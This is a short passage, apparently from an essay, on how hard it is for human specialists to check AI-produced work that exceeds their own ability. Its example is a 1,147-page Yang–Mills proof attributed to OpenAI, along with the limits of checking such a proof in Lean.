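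Epoch AI's staff can still see what is wrong with every report, so they mostly don't yet face the difficulty of judging superior work. Mathematicians already do. The written version of the Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it when Linford wrote about it on 12 November. A specialist who read ten pages a day would need 115 working days to finish it. Lean can check the logic without her, but it can't identify which ideas in the proof are new or whether they would work on other problems. Specialists in other fields would seldom have a tool that could check even the logic.
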